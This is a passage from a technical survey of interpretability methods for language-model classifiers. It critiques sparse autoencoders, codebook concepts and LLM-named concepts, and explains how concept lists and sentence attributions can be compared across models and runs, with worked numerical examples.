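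The third measure, ConceptSim, is meant to show whether a concept has one clear meaning. If it does, the texts that activate it should resemble one another, so the score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of those texts. Because many activations are tiny and probably noise, a clustering step first separates the strong ones from the weak ones.

The experiments covered AG News, IMDB film reviews, and two collections of tweets from the TweetEval benchmark, one with tweets labelled as offensive or not and the other with tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa-v3, two sizes of Pythia, and GPT-J for each task. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the weights fixed and trained only a few vectors to place before the text.

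The methods compared with ClassifSAE included a plain SAE and three that aren't SAEs. Independent component analysis (ICA) splits the activations into statistically independent signals. ConceptSHAP searches for directions from which the model's predictions can be recovered. HI-Concept builds on ConceptSHAP and adds a reward for directions whose removal changes the predictions. The table gives averages over the seven models. Coherence is the standardised ConceptSim score, where 0 is the similarity of an average pair of texts and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

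| Method | Labels kept | Texts activating a concept | Coherence | Labels changed, AG News | IMDB | Offensive tweets | Tweet sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 100% | 0.02 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 31.9% | 0.28 | 7.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 50.5% | 0.12 | 34.2% | 29.2% | 6.6% | 14.0% |
| Plain SAE | 94.9% | 30.1% | 0.19 | 4.2% | 5.6% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
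| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 9.3% | 0.41 | 19.8% | 10.4% | 9.3% | 14.3% |

With ClassifSAE, about two of the 20 concepts are active in an average text, and they are enough to keep 97% of the labels. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a set with just one concept per class, each a paraphrase of its label, could probably keep nearly all the labels too.

HI-Concept changes the most labels for six of the seven models, all except Llama. Its lead comes from AG News and IMDB, while ClassifSAE is slightly ahead on the tweets. HI-Concept's large effects are hard to interpret. For DeBERTa on AG News, removing a single active concept changed the label 81% of the time on average. Twenty separate reasons are unlikely to each be that decisive. Many of the directions probably overlap, and training probably produced directions that disrupt the model effectively. The typical HI-Concept concept is also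 active in half of all texts, so it is unlikely to represent something as specific as "complains about waiting time".

ClassifSAE's advantage in coherence depends on the task. Le Bail and colleagues write that it scored highest for every combination of model and task, but another method scored higher in six of the 28 they report. On AG News, the average similarity of texts that share a concept was 0.15, against 0.06 for ICA, whose scores are close to those of random pairs. On IMDB, the figures were 0.31 and 0.30. Two film reviews can both complain of wasted time and have nothing else in common, so a measure based on overall similarity may miss the concepts that matter for sentiment. The results also come from a single random seed, and SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds can learn different features, according to later work on codebooks.

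ClassifSAE trains faster than HI-Concept, which has to run part of the language model repeatedly during training. For Llama on AG News, training took 14 minutes with ClassifSAE and 84 with HI-Concept.

### Clusters and codebooks

Another way to find concepts in a model's activations is to group similar vectors and treat each group as a concept. Latent Concept Attribution, a method from 2024, does this with vectors for individual words. It collects the vectors of up to 20 occurrences of each word and repeatedly merges the most similar groups until 400 remain. To explain a classification, it finds the words that mattered most for the label and looks up their groups. The same word can fall into different groups in different contexts, so a group can capture more than vocabulary. But the merging compares all pairs of vectors, so the memory it uses grows with the square of the number of vectors.

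*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reduces memory use with a codebook, a list of 400 vectors. A small network maps each activation to its nearest entry, and a second network is trained to rebuild the activation from that entry alone. Training also adjusts the entries until they represent the activations well. The method needed 2.5 gigabytes of memory for 500,000 activations, whereas Latent Concept Attribution needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 and failed on larger collections.

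Yu and colleagues test a concept by removing its direction $v$ from the vector on which the model bases its label:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

Across four models and three tasks (film reviews, toxic comments and AG News), their method changed the model's confidence more than either form of clustering in seven of the twelve settings, though the differences were often small. For RoBERTa on AG News, removing the concept changed 87.5% of the labels, compared with about 83% for each form of clustering.

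Three different methods all find directions whose removal changes most of RoBERTa's labels, which is suspicious. In the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier, the vectors of texts with the same label usually lie close together. A group of such vectors may therefore correspond to the predicted class, and its average direction may only encode the label. Removing that direction would naturally change the label. The effects were smaller in the models that Yu and colleagues only prompted, with 35.4% of AG News labels changing for Llama-2 and 19.6% for Qwen2.5.

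*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes CLVQ-VAE, which also uses a codebook of 400 entries but rebuilds a higher layer's activations from those of a lower one. Layers pass on much of the information they receive, and CLVQ-VAE is designed to capture this repeated information once. To test a concept, Garg and colleagues find the word that contributed most to the model's prediction, look up its codebook entry, and remove that entry's direction from the vector for the whole text. They then measure how well a probe, a small classifier they trained on the intact vectors, still predicts the true class.

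CLVQ-VAE caused the largest drop in accuracy in five of twelve settings, more than any of its four rivals. The most dramatic result was for RoBERTa on film reviews:

| Direction removed | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| None | 87.8% |
| A random direction | 81.9% |
| Another codebook entry in use | 62.0% |
| The entry for the most important word | 5.9% |

The controls show that the choice of direction matters. But a classifier with no information about the sentiment would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 5.9% means that the removal did more than erase information. It moved most of the vectors to the wrong side of the probe's boundary, perhaps to places where the vector of a real review would never be.

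Garg and colleagues also gave the probe an average of the vectors at all tokens, whereas Llama and Qwen choose a label from the vector at the last token. The drops in the probe's accuracy therefore show that the direction carries information about the class, but not that the model's own label would have changed. For Llama, the probe's accuracy fell by at most 13% of its original value.

Fourteen people judged concepts for 19 film reviews, chosen so that the model had labelled about half of them wrongly. They saw a word cloud of the words in the relevant group, but not the review, and guessed the model's label. They were right 78.2% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54.1% with Latent Concept Attribution. They also agreed with one another more with CLVQ-VAE (a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.59). People can evidently recognise a sentiment in these groups, even when the model got the review wrong.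 But a concept that only paraphrased the label would also do very well on this test, because people could easily guess the label from it.

The codebook entries seem to follow the class closely. The word "entertainment" was assigned to one entry in a negative review and to another in a positive one. In the first entry, 91% of the words came from negative reviews, and in the second, 97% came from positive ones. Such entries may reflect a review's sentiment more than the reasons for it.

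### How activations compare with prompting

LLM-driven feature discovery is meant to find features, as an SAE does, but without using activations. A language model lists the notable properties of each text, an embedding model turns these descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones. A language model then names each group. The table compares this method with prompting and the methods above.

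| Method | Access needed | Who supplies the name | Removal inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target model what separates the classes | Its answers | The target model | No |
| LLM-driven feature discovery | Texts or model outputs | A language model, usually not the target | No |
| SAEs, clusters and codebooks | Its activations | A second model or a person | Yes |

Outside researchers can't read the activations of a model they can use only through its developer's interface. Le Bail and colleagues studied models with at most eight billion parameters. For a closed model, researchers have to work with named concepts and test them by editing the texts.

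LLM-driven feature discovery gives clearer reasons than an SAE for applying a feature to a text, because a language model has read the text and judged that the feature fits. It also works on whole passages, which suits concepts such as "adopts a persona", while a standard SAE works token by token and can have thousands of active features over a single conversation. But an SAE feature is a direction in the model's own computation, so researchers can switch it off or strengthen it and observe what happens. LLM-driven discovery produces groups of descriptions of the texts, which have no direct relation to that computation and can miss a property such as the agency marker if the language model doesn't flag it as notable.

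Researchers can also combine the approaches, as Bhan and colleagues did when they looked for directions in a model's activations that match the concepts the model had named. This gives every direction a name from the start, but it doesn't reveal concepts that the model leaves out.

### Why a concept can predict the class without affecting it

A concept can separate the classes without affecting the label. This is easiest to see in the final layer, where the log-odds of "negative" are the dot product of the model's last vector and a fixed vector $w$. Suppose that these vectors have only two components and that $w = (1, 0)$. A typical negative review has the vector $(2, 3)$ and a typical positive one has $(-2, -3)$. The second component separates the two classes more widely than the first, but setting it to zero doesn't change the log-odds of the negative review, which are $2\times 1 + 3\times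 0 = 2$.

A real model could have such a component if its activations encoded a property that often accompanies negative reviews, such as their length, but the model did not use it. ClassifSAE could well pick up this component, since its small classifier learns from anything that correlates with the model's labels. Only the removal test would show that the model does not use it.

A removal test can also miss a concept that the model uses. If two directions carry the same information, removing either one may not change the label. Le Bail and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia-1B on AG News when they removed increasing shares of the concepts for a class. Accuracy at first fell less with the plain SAE than with the other methods, but once all the concepts for a class were removed, it had fallen about as far as with ClassifSAE. The plain SAE's concepts probably carried overlapping information,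 so testing them one at a time made each look unimportant.

The method used to remove a concept also affects the results. Yu and colleagues compared their codebook with SAEs trained by other researchers. For a Qwen model classifying toxic comments, they grouped words by their strongest SAE feature and removed the group's average direction. This changed the model's confidence by 0.09, compared with 0.30 for the codebook. Switching off the five strongest SAE features directly changed it by 0.33. So a claim that one kind of concept affects the model more than another may depend as much on the removal method as on the concepts.

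### Why the name can be wrong

A direction has no name, so a person or another model has to name it. For ClassifSAE, GPT-4 read the 20 sentences that activated a concept most strongly and produced two keywords, such as "Cybersecurity-Spam". GPT-4 had no access to the activations, so it worked like any proposer that reads a group of texts and says what they have in common. Le Bail and colleagues do not report checking these names.

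Such a name can be wrong even if it describes the 20 sentences well. For example, if the concept that responded to the agency marker has mostly reports about wars and elections among its strongest examples, a namer will probably call it "international politics" and ignore the marker because it looks like clutter. The name can also be right for the strongest examples and wrong for the rest, because a concept may respond strongly to one thing and weakly to several others. The coherence score doesn't catch either mistake because it measures whether the texts resemble one another, and political reports do, whatever the model is responding to.

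A better check is to test the concept's name on new texts. Suppose the concept is active in 100 of 1,000 new articles. An annotator who knows only the name "international politics" marks 200 articles, including 60 of those 100. The name then fits 60% of the articles that activate the concept, but it also fits 140 articles that don't. Something other than the named topic must account for the difference, and the 40 active articles that the annotator did not mark might reveal it.

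The researcher can then edit the text to test what triggers the concept. If the marker "(AFP) AFP" triggers it, deleting the marker from an article and keeping the rest of the report should lower the concept's activation. Replacing the politics with basketball and keeping the marker should leave the activation high. If deleting the marker also changes the label, the researcher has found a driving concept that could easily be missing from every list of named concepts. The researcher can't simply look up the same direction in another model, because two models have different internal coordinates.

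## How can two sets of concepts be compared?

Named concepts are easier to compare across models than directions in the models' activations. They are in ordinary language, so a researcher can count how many concepts two lists share. This count can be hard to interpret because two models may word the same concept differently or apply the same words to different texts, and one model's list can change from run to run.

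### Two lists of five

Suppose two models have labelled the same film reviews, and each has named five concepts that separate the negative reviews from the positive ones.

| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| Says the film wasted the viewer's time | Says the film wasted the viewer's time |
| Complains about the dialogue | Finds the characters' lines unnatural |
| Criticises the acting | Says the cast gives weak performances |
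| Mentions leaving before the end | Calls the plot predictable |
| Compares the film unfavourably with an earlier one | Uses sarcasm |

The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts on the two lists together. The overlap coefficient divides by the length of the shorter list instead:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}, \qquad O(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}.$$

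Only the first row has identical wording, so the lists share one of nine distinct phrases, and their Jaccard similarity is 1/9, or 0.11. But most readers would also match the second and third rows by meaning. The lists then share three of seven distinct concepts, and the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. The overlap coefficient rises from 1/5 to 3/5.

Jaccard similarity and the overlap coefficient carry the same information when the two lists are the same length, but they can differ when one list is longer. If one model names five concepts and another names the same five plus fifteen more, the Jaccard similarity is 0.25 and the overlap coefficient is 1. Jaccard similarity counts the extra concepts as disagreement, while the overlap coefficient ignores them. A model that named every concept it could would therefore have an overlap coefficient near 1 with every other model.

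### Matching descriptions by meaning

To match concepts by meaning automatically, a researcher turns each description into an embedding and computes the cosine similarity between every concept on one list and every concept on the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For two lists of $n$ concepts, the score is

$$S(A,B) = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}),$$

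where $\pi$ gives each concept $a_i$ its own partner on the other list. The algorithm may pass over the closest pair of all if choosing it would leave other concepts with poor partners.

If the five rows of the table have similarities of 1.00, 0.82, 0.79, 0.41 and 0.35, the average is 0.67. This includes the last two rows, where the paired concepts have little in common, because the algorithm has to pair every concept with something. Counting only pairs above a threshold avoids this, but the result then depends on the threshold. At 0.7 there are three matches and the Jaccard similarity is 3/7, while at 0.4 there are four matches and it is 4/6. It's best to have people judge a sample of pairs to choose the threshold. They would also catch opposites such as "praises the acting" and "criticises the acting", which an embedding may place close together because they share a topic.

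*Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation* (Gu, Zhou and Xu, 2026) used this kind of matching to test whether its concepts were stable. Its method sorts video clips of conversations into groups by what the speaker is trying to do. A language model that can also process video then compares each group with its nearest neighbour and names the difference in two to six words, such as "requesting help". Gu, Zhou and Xu ran the whole procedure with five random seeds, which changed the groups and the clips that represented them. The average similarity of matched phrases was 0.915. One seed scored about 0.89 against each of the others, while the other four scored between 0.92 and 0.94 against each other. With only two runs, the result would have depended on whether that seed was one of them.

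An average of 0.915 needs a reference point, such as the score for phrases from unrelated groups. All the phrases are short and have the same grammatical form, which could give even unrelated ones high similarity scores. *LoCo* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recognising objects in images, reports the average cosine similarity between the names of different object categories. It was 0.76 to 0.81 with CLIP, a widely used model that embeds images and text, but 0.14 to 0.24 for the same categories with text vectors from another method, which had been trained for recognising several objects at once. A cosine of 0.8 can therefore indicate a close match in one embedding but be typical of different categories in another.

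One-to-one matching also works badly when one model's concepts are broader than another's. If one model has the concept "complains about the writing" and another has separate concepts for complaints about the dialogue, the plot and the ending, the broad concept can match only one of the three. The other two count as differences, even if the three together cover the same complaints.

### Comparing the texts that concepts pick out

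Some of these problems disappear if one compares where the concepts apply instead of how they are worded. A single annotator marks every text for both concepts. If $T_a$ is the set of texts with concept $a$ and $T_b$ the set with concept $b$, their agreement is

$$J_T(a,b) = \frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{|T_a\cup T_b|}.$$

Cohen's kappa can also compare two concepts, with each treated as an annotator. The earlier concepts of wasted time and a better pastime are worded differently, but 63 of the 70 reviews that contain either one contain both. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets of reviews is therefore 0.90, and kappa is 0.92.

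Comparing the texts that fit each concept also shows when one concept is broader than another. Suppose 50 reviews complain about the dialogue, and 100 complain about the writing, including all of those 50. The Jaccard similarity is only 0.5, but the overlap coefficient is 1, which shows that the narrow concept lies inside the broad one. If one model uses a broad concept that another splits into several, the researcher can compare the texts that fit the broad concept with all the texts that fit any of the narrower ones.

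This measure can't distinguish concepts that have different meanings but apply to the same texts. If nearly every reviewer who complains of wasted time also finds the plot dull, the two concepts look identical in this dataset, but they might apply to different texts in another. Only an edit test can show which concept each model responds to.

### Comparing importance

Two models can share a list and still rank its concepts differently. Given a measure of importance, such as how many labels change when an edit removes the concept, the researcher ranks the concepts for each model and computes Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

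$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of concept $i$ and $n$ is the number of concepts. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

The lists for models A and B share only three concepts, which have six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in six. Merging the lists and testing all seven concepts on both models gives a better comparison. It also shows whether a concept on only one model's list affects the other model's labels. Sarcasm, for example, might lower model A's log-odds as much as model B's, even though it is only on model B's list.

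Ranks don't show how large the effects are. The complaint about time could rank first for both models even if removing it changes 30 labels in 100 for one and only 3 in 100 for the other. A comparison should therefore include the effect sizes alongside the correlation.

### What one model scores against itself

The similarity of 3/7 between models A and B is evidence that they differ only if lists from repeated runs of the same model are more similar than that. If model A, run again on the same texts, returns a list that also scores about 3/7 against its first one, the comparison has not shown a difference between the models.

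A similarity of 3/7 doesn't show much agreement either. If there were only ten plausible complaints about a film, two models that each picked five at random would share 2.5 on average, for a Jaccard similarity of about 1/3. With twenty plausible complaints, they would share 1.25, for a similarity of about 1/7. So a similarity should be compared with both the similarity between repeated runs of the same model and the similarity between unrelated lists.

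*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares models' whole answers using both embeddings and BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. Its score is high if answers from different models are nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model, relative to random pairs. The score was 0.905 with embeddings and 0.341 with BLEU. The answers had similar meanings but different wording, so counting identical phrases alone would have exaggerated how much the models differ.

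A baseline can also confirm a difference. In *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026), models replied many times to the same messages, without seeing the earlier conversation. Replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.751 to 0.780, compared with 0.443 to 0.595 for replies from different models. The study compared replies rather than concepts, but a similar gap in concept lists would be good evidence that the models name different concepts.

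*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) compared named themes, which are closer to concepts, across six runs per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent, with an average kappa of 0.907 and cosine similarities mostly between 0.78 and 0.91. Even so, its six consensus themes had a consistency of 50% to 83%, meaning each appeared in three to five of the six runs, so a single run would probably have missed some.

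### Stable runs, unstable wordings

Comparisons need to vary the wording of a prompt as well as repeat it, because a model can give the same answer every time to one wording and a very different answer to another. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistical results on gene activity and asked each to select genes from it. When asked to choose 20 genes from a group of borderline cases, each model selected exactly the same genes in all ten runs.

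Riasat then compared two wordings of a similar request. The Jaccard similarity between the resulting selections was 1.00 for Claude, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini. If every selection had 20 genes, GPT-5.2 kept 17 of them when the wording changed, and Gemini kept 3. One wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so Gemini's selection may have changed because the emphasis did. The same could easily happen with concepts, even when two questions look interchangeable. A model asked "What are the most important differences between these groups?" might leave out minor details of style that it would include if asked "What separates these groups?"

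Stability also doesn't measure correctness. Claude was the most stable model in this experiment, but in the borderline task it chose none of the genes in the statistical reference. In another ranking task, it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. A model that repeats common opinion about bad films regardless of the reviews it reads would also get a perfect stability score.

### When the measure decides the result

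Li and colleagues provide the clearest case of measures that disagree, and they also give baselines for how much results differ between runs and between wordings. Their system uses information about which object categories can apply to the same point in an image (for example, "dog" is compatible with "animal" but not with "car"). To get this information, they gave a language model the full list of category names and asked which ones are compatible. The answer forms a graph with an edge between each pair of compatible categories. They therefore compared sets of edges rather than sets of concepts, but the measures work the same way.

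The baselines come from five runs of one prompt on GPT-5.5 and from three wordings of that prompt. The comparison between models also includes Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. All figures are averages over pairs of graphs.

| Image dataset (number of categories) | Jaccard: repeated runs | Jaccard: reworded prompts | Jaccard: four models | Overlap: repeated runs | Overlap: reworded prompts | Overlap: four models |
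|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (20) | 77.0% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 97.6% | 88.4% | 93.9% |
| COCO (80) | 73.1% | 71.8% | 35.8% | 90.6% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| NUS-WIDE (81) | 69.1% | 63.9% | 40.9% | 90.0% | 87.3% | 84.5% |
| Visual Genome (150) | 66.7% | 52.3% | 48.9% | 88.9% | 77.4% | 79.7% |

Between models, the Jaccard similarity ranges from 35.8% to 70.3%, and the overlap from 79.7% to 93.9%. On VOC, the four models' sets of concepts are more similar to one another than GPT-5.5's sets are when the prompt is reworded, so there is no sign of a difference between the models. On COCO, the Jaccard similarity between models is half that between wordings, but the overlap is about the same, so only the Jaccard similarity suggests a large difference between the models.

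The graphs' different sizes explain this. On COCO, they have between 98 and 456 edges, so even if the smallest graph lay entirely inside the largest, their Jaccard similarity would be only 98/456, or 21%. The models mostly agree on the clearest cases of compatible categories and differ mainly in how many doubtful cases they accept. Across all four datasets, the overlap between models is never more than three points below the overlap between wordings. Someone who reported only Jaccard similarity would wrongly conclude that the models apply different concepts of compatibility.

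These baselines describe only GPT-5.5, and the other three models may be more or less stable. The different graphs also made little difference to the final task, where the average F1-score, a measure of accuracy, stayed between 58.1% and 58.6%. (Different concept sets can likewise be equally good at predicting a class.)

### Separating proposer, annotator and target model

A fair comparison must also establish which step produced the difference. If each model labels the reviews, names the concepts and marks which texts contain them, the final lists may differ because the models classify differently, describe the same groups in different terms, or mark a concept as present more or less readily. The method of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues uses the target model for all three steps, so its results don't show which cause is responsible. Researchers can separate the causes by changing the model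 used for one step at a time.

| Role that changes | What stays the same | What a difference beyond the baseline suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Texts, proposer, annotator | Different properties go with the two models' labels |
| Proposer | Texts, target model's labels, annotator | The proposers describe the same groups differently |
| Annotator | Texts, list of concepts | The annotators understand the definitions differently |

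Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, separated two of these roles. Five models generated categories for software problems, such as types of coding error, and a fixed panel of three models sorted the problems into them. With one of the two generation methods, the five generators scored almost the same, each covering 87% to 90% of the categories that human experts had defined. This score matches names approximately and doesn't penalise extra categories.

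They differed on other measures. GPT-5.2 produced on average 1.9 times as many categories as the experts, while Gemini 3 Pro produced about the same number. The panel's agreement on which problems belonged in which category, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two annotators), ranged from 0.57 for DeepSeek's categories to 0.65 for Gemini's. The same panel applied every set, so this gap reflects the categories and not a change of annotators. The panel could still have affected the gap, though, because all three members had also generated categories and might have found their own easier to apply.

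For film reviews, a sound design would give both models the same texts in the same order, with three wordings of the prompt and five runs of each. That makes 15 lists per model. Let $S_{AA}$ be the average similarity between two of model A's lists, $S_{BB}$ the same for model B, and $S_{AB}$ the average similarity between a list from A and a list from B. The difference between the models is then

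$$D = \frac{S_{AA}+S_{BB}}{2} - S_{AB}.$$

It's safest to average only over pairs of lists from different prompt wordings, so that a model doesn't look self-consistent merely because it answered the same prompt twice. If $S_{AA}$ is 0.45, $S_{BB}$ is 0.41 and $S_{AB}$ is 0.43, $D$ is zero, so the lists differ no more between A and B than they do within each. If $S_{AA}$ and $S_{BB}$ are instead 0.70 and 0.66, and $S_{AB}$ is still 0.43, $D$ is 0.25.

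To check that such a value isn't due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the models' names among the lists within each wording, recompute $D$, and repeat this a few thousand times. If few of the shuffled values reach 0.25, the difference is probably real for these reviews. An ordinary significance test on the pairs would overstate the evidence for a difference, because each list appears in many pairs. The researcher should also repeat the procedure on several samples of reviews, since both models might name unusual concepts for one sample.

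When the two sets of concepts come from different target models, the models may give most reviews the same label. It then helps to show the proposer only the reviews on which they disagree, as when comparing a model with the true labels. One group contains the reviews that only model A labeled negative, and the other contains those that only model B labeled negative.

### Comparing directions inside different models

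Activation concepts need another approach, because two models' vectors have different coordinates and may not even have the same length. What one can compare is how the concepts relate to one another within each model. If $v_i^{(m)}$ is the direction of concept $i$ in model $m$, the researcher computes the cosine similarity of every pair of concepts,

$$R^{(m)}_{ij} = \cos\big(v_i^{(m)}, v_j^{(m)}\big),$$

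and then compares the resulting tables. Suppose the direction for wasted time is close to the one for boredom and far from the one for bad dialogue in both models. Then the concept has similar neighbours in both, whatever the individual numbers in the vectors are. This is called representational similarity analysis.

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) compares how three models represent 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories that express one side and 1,000 matching stories that express the other. The researchers fed these stories to models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each with eight or nine billion parameters. They represented each concept as a direction, the difference between a model's average activations on the two sets of stories. Within each model, they measured how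 similar each concept's direction was to the other 1,035, then correlated those similarities between models. The median Spearman correlation was 0.987. Agreement was lowest for procedural concepts such as "exact closed-form solution", at 0.868.

All three models processed the same stories, though, so some of the shared geometry may come from the stories. Word counts alone distinguished the two sides of a typical pair almost perfectly. But when Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words, the direction barely changed for eight of the ten concepts they tested in Qwen, so a few distinctive words can't be the whole explanation. A useful further control would be to compute the same similarity table from word counts and see how closely it matches the models' tables.

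How similar the models appear also depends on the measure. Scherbakov and colleagues also looked up the 20 words that each direction makes a model most likely to produce. For the same concept in two models, these sets had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.028, compared with 0.001 for different concepts. Word fragments and words in other languages explain some of the low score, but among complete English words it was still 0.055. The concepts have almost the same neighbours in all three models, but each model links them to largely different words.

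This method compares concepts that the researchers chose beforehand, so it can't find a concept that only one model has. It also doesn't show whether either model uses the concepts to classify anything.

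## Do model families classify sentiment and topic by the same concepts?

Models from different families usually give a film review the same label, but they may base it on different concepts. The most direct test would be to elicit named concepts from several families on the same texts and compare the lists. No published study seems to have done this for sentiment, diagnosis and response quality with the necessary controls. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues cover these three tasks, but their method can't show which step a difference comes from. The other evidence is indirect, and the most detailed concerns which sentences a model's answer depends on.

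### Similar answers, different sentences

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta compared four Llama models, four Qwen models, two GPT models and one Gemini model. They left out Claude and GPT-5 because users can't get token probabilities from either. In all of their benchmarks the model picks from fixed labels, but none involves sentiment or topic. BoolQ, the main benchmark, has true-or-false questions about a passage. In ANLI, the model decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. RACE has multiple-choice questions from reading exams, and in WinoGrande the model chooses which of two options fills a gap in a sentence.

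For each BoolQ prompt $x$, the researchers computed the log-odds $\ell(x)$ of "true" against "false", adding up the probabilities of spelling variants such as "True" and "TRUE". They then deleted one sentence $i$ and computed the log-odds again. The sentence's attribution is the difference:

$$a_i(x) = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i}).$$

If deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds from 3.0 to 0.5, its attribution is 2.5. A negative attribution means the sentence pushed the model towards "false". To compare two models, the researchers computed the squared correlation ($r^2$) between the models' log-odds over 3,270 prompts, and between their attributions over 27,516 deletions.

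The medians given earlier, 0.72 for log-odds and 0.45 for attributions, are across all 55 pairs of models. Chlenski and colleagues conclude from them that models often give the same answer for different reasons. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions fell to 0.17.

Random variation explains very little of the disagreement. The researchers ran every model five times, and even for the two noisiest models, variation between runs would only have lowered the $r^2$ to 0.91. To estimate how much two models would agree without responding to what a sentence says, they shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where the models gave the same answers. This left an $r^2$ of 0.175, nearly all of it from deleting the question, which moves any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage, shuffling lowered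 the $r^2$ from 0.40 to 0.02. So the models respond to some of the same evidence, but far from all of it.

The contrast with 0.72 is less secure because the log-odds form two clusters, one for questions whose correct answer is "true" and one for those whose correct answer is "false". If two models mostly answer correctly, their log-odds will correlate strongly even if they are confident about different questions. Attributions don't have this problem, because subtracting one log-odds from another cancels the distance between the clusters. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within each cluster.

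| BoolQ questions | $r^2$ of log-odds | $r^2$ of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The models agree much better on answers than on attributions largely because the comparison mixes questions with different correct answers. Among questions with the same correct answer, this gap nearly disappears, and it reverses when both models are right. The models' attributions still agree only moderately.

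Agreement also varies widely between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues measured how often the same sentence in the passage had the most influence on both Qwen 2.5-14B and GPT-4o. In the one-third of prompts where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence, the two models matched 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o in 63% of the first group, so some of the agreement comes from evidence that is easy to identify.

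The researchers also compared Qwen with six models, including GPT-4o, on the same third of prompts. When one of these models answered wrongly, its top sentence matched Qwen's in 66% to 80% of cases if Qwen made the same mistake, but in only 40% to 49% if Qwen answered correctly. Models therefore seem to depend on the same parts of the text more often when they agree on a label, even a wrong one, than when they disagree.

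### Agreement within a family

Models from the same family respond to the same sentences slightly more often than models from different families. The table gives the median agreement between pairs of models. For ANLI and RACE, which have more than two labels, it gives a related statistic, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Log-odds, same family | Log-odds, different families | Attributions, same family | Attributions, different families |
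|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| RACE | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| WinoGrande | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Attributions agree more within families than between them on every benchmark except WinoGrande, while log-odds agree slightly less within families on all of them. These differences are small, and only 13 of the 55 pairs come from the same family. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, agrees poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens. It is in three of the 13 same-family pairs but only seven of the 42 others, so it probably lowers the same-family medians more than the cross-family ones. Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B had the highest $r^2$ of any pair, 0.83 for attributions on BoolQ,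 but they are the same size and close in version, so their similarity may not extend to other Llama models.

Two models from the same family can give similar classifications but respond differently to new instructions. On ANLI, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the original instructions with ten alternatives. The log-odds of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still agreed closely under these alternatives ($r^2$ = 0.84), but the changes that the new instructions caused in one model barely matched those in the other ($r^2$ = 0.10).

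### Why a shared sentence isn't a shared concept

Attributions are assigned to pieces of the input, and a sentence can express several concepts, so two models can have the same attributions but use different concepts. The film review used earlier to test two complaints contains the sentence "The dialogue sounds like a washing machine manual, and I want those two and a half hours back." Deleting it might lower the log-odds of "negative" equally in two models, although one responds to the complaint about dialogue and the other to the complaint about time. Attributions can also differ when the models use the same concept. If a reviewer complains of wasted time in the first sentence and again in the last, one model may depend more on the first and another on the last.

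It's also unclear whether the figures would be higher or lower for sentiment. The answer to a true-or-false question is often in one sentence, while the sentiment of a review tends to be spread over many. Removing one complaint out of six may rarely change any model's label, which would leave little to compare.

### Similar sentiment scores, different justifications

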